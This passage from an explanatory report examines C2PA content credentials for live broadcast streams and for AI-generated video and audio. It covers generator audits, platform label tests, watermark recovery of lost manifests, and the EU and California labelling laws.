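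The player named WDR as the producer and Unified Streaming, the packaging company, as the signer. Viewers may not appreciate the difference, but they were relying on Unified Streaming for the statement that the programme was WDR's. The announcement calls the system a prototype and gives no audience figures or failure rates.

Kirk Haller describes an earlier demonstration of Verifiable Segment Info in which a DASH player marked any segment that failed verification and kept playing. That is probably the right default for news, because a faulty certificate could otherwise black out a genuine broadcast during an emergency.

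### Streams outside the MP4 family

The live methods in C2PA version 2.3 cover only fragmented MP4 and closely related formats, although C2PA announced the version as enabling live video for "broadcast and streaming". IBC's *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026), the programme entry for a talk in September, names MPEG-TS and WebRTC as important exceptions. MPEG-TS is the packaging that much of digital television uses. Browsers use WebRTC for video calls, and some broadcasters use it to send live pictures with very little delay. WebRTC sends encoded video without a file wrapper, so there is no box to hold a manifest.

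The speaker, Andoni Morales Alastruey of the software company Fluendo, proposed signing the compressed video itself. The method, called Digitally Signed Content, works with the H.264, H.265 and H.266 video formats. Fluendo planned to demonstrate it by encoding a live source in H.265, sending it through a WebRTC server and checking the signatures at the other end.

*Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level* (Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism in which the encoder adds three kinds of message to the video stream. The first marks the start of signed content, specifies the hash method and points to the signer's certificate. The second assigns pictures to separate groups, so that a service can drop one group, for example to lower the frame rate, without invalidating the rest. The third contains the signature, which covers the hashes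 of the current stretch of video and the one before it.

Including the hash of the previous stretch exposes any removal, insertion or reordering. However, when a viewer joins midway, the player cannot immediately verify the first stretch it receives, because it lacks the hash of the one before. When the next stretch passes verification, it confirms the first as well. The encoder can also sign markers for the beginning and end of a programme and for points where advertisements may be inserted. A player could then distinguish a planned break from an unsigned clip inserted by someone else, which the library for Verifiable Segment Info cannot do by itself.

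If picture and sound are signed separately, a forger could combine genuine pictures from one speech with genuine audio from another, and each track would pass its own check. The design by Pfaff and colleagues also lets the encoder put the same signed identifier in both tracks, so that a player can confirm that they belong together. In 2025 the MPEG audio group was still developing the audio part of this method.

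Signatures inside the video cover the compressed data rather than the wrapper, so they survive remuxing but not re-encoding, which replaces that data. A service that makes new quality levels still has to sign each one.

Over-the-air television remains the largest gap. Kodera describes the goal as "glass to glass", with credentials intact from the camera lens to the viewer's screen, and reports that Japanese broadcasters cannot yet carry them in the broadcast signal. Signing inside the video could help because it supports the formats that most digital television uses, but television sets would need software to check the signatures, and people keep their sets for many years. Sodagar's draft includes a broadcast workflow but deliberately leaves the wrapper and the manifest format to other standards. Simmons and Winograd, of the watermarking company Verance, have studied how C2PA's signed metadata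 could work with the picture and sound watermarks that ATSC, the American television standards body, has already defined.

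## AI-generated video and audio, and what survives upload

Broadcasters sign footage to show where it came from, and makers of AI video generators use the same kind of signed record to disclose that a clip is synthetic. Signing is easier for these companies than for a newsroom because each controls the software that creates the file and can add a manifest before anyone downloads it. Most problems arise when someone posts the clip.

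### Sora

OpenAI's Sora 2 generated realistic video with sound, which people could share in its app. OpenAI launched it at the end of September 2025 and closed it on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) stated that all outputs had a visible watermark at launch and that "All Sora videos also embed C2PA metadata". Its later *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) repeated the sentence about C2PA, but by then only "many outputs" had the visible watermark.

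One user who tested downloads from Sora's website disputed this. Most accounts could download only videos with the visible watermark, and neither the Content Credentials checking site nor C2PA's command-line tool found a manifest in those files. Subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could also download videos without the watermark, and these did contain a manifest.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a Sora clip whose credential included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". The article does not state which plan the reporters used or whether the clip had a visible watermark. If it was a Pro download without a watermark, the Post's result agrees with the user's. If not, OpenAI may have treated files differently at different times, or the user's result may not have held for every download. Either way, OpenAI's "all"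 was too broad, because the Post also reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the watermark nor the credential.

The gap mattered because people could remove the visible watermark, and services for doing so appeared online within weeks of the launch. A file with neither the watermark nor a manifest would have had nothing that the public could check. OpenAI also embedded invisible markers, but kept the detector for its own use.

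### What 19 video models attach

Other generators vary at least as much. For *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (November 2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues bought 605 clips from 19 commercial models to find out whether a customer who orders an expensive model through a reseller can prove which model made the video. Of the 605 clips, 335 had a C2PA manifest and 209 had the label that China's GB 45438 standard prescribes. The other 61, all from ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro, had neither.

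These figures can't be read as market shares, because nine of the models contributed only one clip each, all the clips came through one reseller, OpenRouter, and Google's Veo is missing because the requests for it failed. Labeling practice also changes quickly. Eight days later, the team bought another clip from Kling 3.0 Pro, and this one had a C2PA manifest as well as the Chinese label.

The Chinese label names the company that made the video and gives the file an ID. It has fields for checking integrity, but an outsider cannot use them without the company's method and keys. C2PA manifests are open to anyone's inspection, which makes the differences between their signers easy to see:

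- **BytePlus**, which sells ByteDance's newer Seedance models, signed properly and named the exact model. All 187 clips in the main audit passed, and each named the model the team had ordered. But the certificates lead to an authority that Mozilla accepts for email and that is not on C2PA's trust list. The team accepted the signer only because it had decided in advance which BytePlus certificates to trust.
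- **Grok**, from xAI, attached a manifest to all 142 of its clips. Each one came with its own freshly made certificate authority, marked "LOCAL USE ONLY". Such a signature can show that a clip has not changed since signing, but anyone could make a certificate of this kind and write "Grok Imagine" in the manifest.
- **Runway** had the opposite problem. The certificate in its one clip led to an authority on C2PA's list, yet the checker rejected the credential as invalid.

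The remaining C2PA file came from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.3, whose certificate traces back to the same email authority as BytePlus's. So a checking tool that used only C2PA's default list would apparently not have graded any of the 335 files as trusted. A count of files with manifests therefore shows how many companies have added the feature, but very little about how many viewers could confirm who signed them.

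The Seedance manifests that Mei and colleagues inspected also lacked a trusted timestamp, so they will expire with the signing certificate.

### Between the download and the feed

People often run a video through a converter or an editing app before posting it, and platforms usually re-encode what they receive. Mei and colleagues tested this step with the conversion program FFmpeg, using three clips each from Seedance and Grok and one each from FLUX.3 and Runway. Remuxing removed every C2PA manifest, and so did re-encoding, even when they told the program to copy the metadata.

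The sample is tiny, but the result was the same every time, and a program that drops a manifest from one MP4 will probably drop it from others. The Chinese labels were also lost by default, but all nine tested survived once the team switched on metadata copying, probably because FFmpeg recognises them as ordinary tags.

Platforms could do better than FFmpeg, since they control their own conversion software. A platform can read a credential when the file arrives, keep it (in practice by signing the new version), and display something to viewers, but it may do one of these without the others. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

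In October 2025, the Post tested whether eight platforms would keep and display a credential. Reporters posted their Sora clip, with its credential, using the default settings. All eight platforms removed the credential, and none gave users another way to inspect it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video might not be real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open. The test used only one clip, but it was an easy case because the file was recent, came from a well-known generator, and had an intact manifest that declared AI use.

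Indicator ran a larger test, which measured only the labels. For an audit in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label AI content. The IPTC published more detail on which signals each platform seemed to read. The table combines these findings with the Post's.

| Platform | Kept the credential, October 2025 | Read C2PA data, March 2026 | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
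|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | No | Yes | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | OpenAI's, but not Google's | 67% |
| YouTube | No | Yes | About half |
| TikTok | No | Yes, according to TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | No | Apparently not | 15 of 105 images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for first place at 67%, but they failed in different ways. LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, whose generator wrote an ordinary, unsigned metadata tag instead of a manifest. Pinterest read that tag and OpenAI's manifests but missed Google's, because Google used a newer and more complex version of C2PA. If about a third of the posts came from each company, either failure would produce that score.

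A label may not appear even when the generator follows the standard and the platform supports it. The IPTC recommends that generators write both the signed manifest and the plain tag. That would help today's platforms, but anyone can edit the plain tag, so a platform that trusts the tag as much as the manifest makes it easy to add false labels.

The figures combine images and video, so the share for video alone may be quite different. In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, platforms had labelled only 169 of 516 posts. By March, every platform except Instagram had improved.

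### What the platforms do now

YouTube has the most detailed rules. In October 2024 it introduced the label "Captured with a camera" for real footage, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). YouTube requires labelled videos to be recorded with a device or app that supports C2PA version 2.1 or later, with no edits to the sound or pictures. The label appears in the expanded description. YouTube warns that a video without the label has not necessarily been altered, and that a video with it may show a screen filmed by a camera.

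The ban on edits makes the label nearly useless for news. An eyewitness who uploads a clip straight from a phone that signs its video can get the label, but the protest report edited in Premiere could not, even if its history is complete. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026) reported in May that Google would soon add credentials to video from its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones, so more phones will be able to record clips that qualify.

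YouTube adds a disclosure when a valid credential shows that AI made the entire video. It may also add an "Info from" line naming the signer. A real report with a few seconds of AI-generated background does not meet that condition, so any disclosure depends on the uploader or YouTube's own detection.

YouTube has since moved its labels for realistic AI content to more visible positions, directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, it has also been introducing automatic labels since May 2026 for realistic AI videos whose creators have not disclosed the use of AI. A creator can change an automatic label, but not one that comes from a credential declaring the whole video to be AI-made. This gives creators an incentive to remove the manifest before uploading, which takes one pass through FFmpeg,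 because doing so gives them more control over the label.

TikTok also reads credentials. It announced in November 2025 that it would add invisible watermarks to videos made with its own AI tools, because labels disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. TikTok (2025) reported labelling 1.3 billion videos, and by July 2026 C2PA reported more than 3 billion items. Those totals combine credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations, so they don't show how many labels came from a credential. They also don't show how many AI videos TikTok missed.

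Instagram is behind on C2PA labels, though TechSpot reported in May 2026 that it would soon support them. It adds an "AI info" badge to posts it detects as AI-made or AI-edited. It also introduced an optional AI tag for creators that May, as eMarketer's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* describes.

Google Photos shows viewers more than any of these labels do. Its "How this was made" panel summarises the credentials of both videos and photos and lists the companies that signed them, most recent first.

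### Recovering a lost manifest

If a platform discards a video's manifest, a soft binding can reconnect the two through the picture or sound, which the platform still has to play. When the generator creates a video, it can embed an invisible watermark containing an ID number, or compute a fingerprint, which is a compact summary of how the video looks or sounds. It then stores a copy of the signed manifest online under that ID or fingerprint.

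When someone finds a re-encoded copy with no manifest, the checking tool decodes the ID from the picture, or computes a new fingerprint and searches for close matches, and then downloads the stored manifest. The tool can still check the signature, but the hash no longer matches the video. A person or a program therefore has to compare the video with the record, for example with a thumbnail in the manifest, to make sure that they belong together.

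A watermark has to be added before the file leaves the generator. A fingerprint can be computed for any existing file without changing it, but different videos can have similar fingerprints. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of images, audio and video, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend reviewing matches by hand. They add that storing fingerprints for every frame and the soundtrack is expensive, and they would reserve fingerprinting for investigations in high-risk cases.

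Their main recommendation is to combine manifests with watermarks. A manifest is detailed and hard to forge but easy to lose, while a watermark survives ordinary platform processing but holds little information, and an attacker can add a false one to a genuine recording. If the watermark leads to a signed manifest, the checker recovers the detail and has a signature to test. Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only two kinds of result: a valid manifest in the file, or a valid manifest recovered through a watermark. Investigators could also see weaker signals.

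Microsoft is a founder of C2PA and has an interest in its success, but the company acknowledges in the study that skilled attackers can remove even good watermarks. A public detector makes this easier, since an attacker can keep altering a file and testing it until the detector finds nothing. That helps explain why OpenAI kept its Sora detector private and why only TikTok can read TikTok's watermark. But a watermark that only one company can read doesn't help when the video appears on another platform.

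The two signals can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI-generated picture can have both a valid manifest that presents it as a person's work and a watermark that identifies it as AI-made. Both pass verification because they are checked separately. This can happen without breaking the cryptography, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose the use of AI.

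In principle, the remedy is simply to check both signals and flag any disagreement. A combined check by Nemecek and colleagues correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including cropped and compressed ones, but they tested only still images. The same contradiction could arise in video and audio, where the two checks are just as separate. The perfect score may not carry over, because a video watermark has to survive frame-rate changes, cuts and repeated compression.

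### Speech and music

AI companies rely more on watermarks for sound than for pictures. OpenAI puts both a C2PA manifest and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in the images its tools generate, but lists only SynthID for audio. Audio files can carry manifests too, and Premiere can already sign WAV and MP3 files.

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI extended the watermark to supported audio and opened its public checker to audio files, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). A listener can upload a suspicious voice message to check whether it contains OpenAI's mark. A negative result proves little, because another company's model may have made the recording. The watermark also does not provide a signed history of who edited the recording afterwards, which a manifest could.

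ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, has also adopted SynthID. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names ElevenLabs as a partner along with Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI. A watermark shared by several companies could become more useful for audio than separate private ones, if the public can check audio from all of those companies in one place. It is less clear whether ElevenLabs or the music generator Suno also signs its audio with C2PA manifests.

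There is little public evidence that music or podcast services show credentials to listeners. Indicator's audits and the Post's test covered only images and video, and nobody has published comparable figures for sound. A radio producer who signs an MP3 today can expect other newsrooms and investigators to use the credential, but very few listeners to do so.

### The labelling laws

Until August 2026, most of these companies were acting on voluntary commitments. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) explains that the rules require providers, the companies behind the AI systems, to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form, and deployers, who use the systems, to disclose deepfakes.

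Generators that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The accompanying code of practice calls for providers to use several layers of marking, which fits Microsoft's recommendation to combine a manifest with a watermark. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law also applies to providers that do not sign.

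California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the content they generate, with details such as the company's name, the system's version and the date. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free tool that anyone can use to check whether their system made an image, video or sound recording. State authorities can seek penalties, but individuals cannot sue under the act, according to Morgan Lewis (2026).

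Early compliance was poor. That month, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such tools at 13 companies, including ElevenLabs and Suno. Seven did not appear to have one, and only one of the others had a tool that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

The part of California's law that addresses the Post's findings takes effect in January 2027. Large platforms will then have to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when the data reliably shows that AI made or substantially altered something, and let users inspect the data. They must also keep the data where technically feasible. Broadcasters' prototypes already sign video again after converting it, so a platform would seem to have a weak case if it argued that re-encoding makes this impossible.

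Young and colleagues warn that the law's wording could let a platform comply by showing viewers false information, because ordinary photo metadata also follows widely adopted standards and anyone can change it. They also object that the law calls for disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which no current method achieves against a determined attacker.

From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders will have to offer hidden disclosures in new devices for sale in California and switch them on by default. That could greatly increase the number of signed genuine recordings. The law does not ban the distribution of software that removes provenance data. According to ComplexDiscovery, an earlier California bill would have banned such tools, but it died in the legislature in August 2024.
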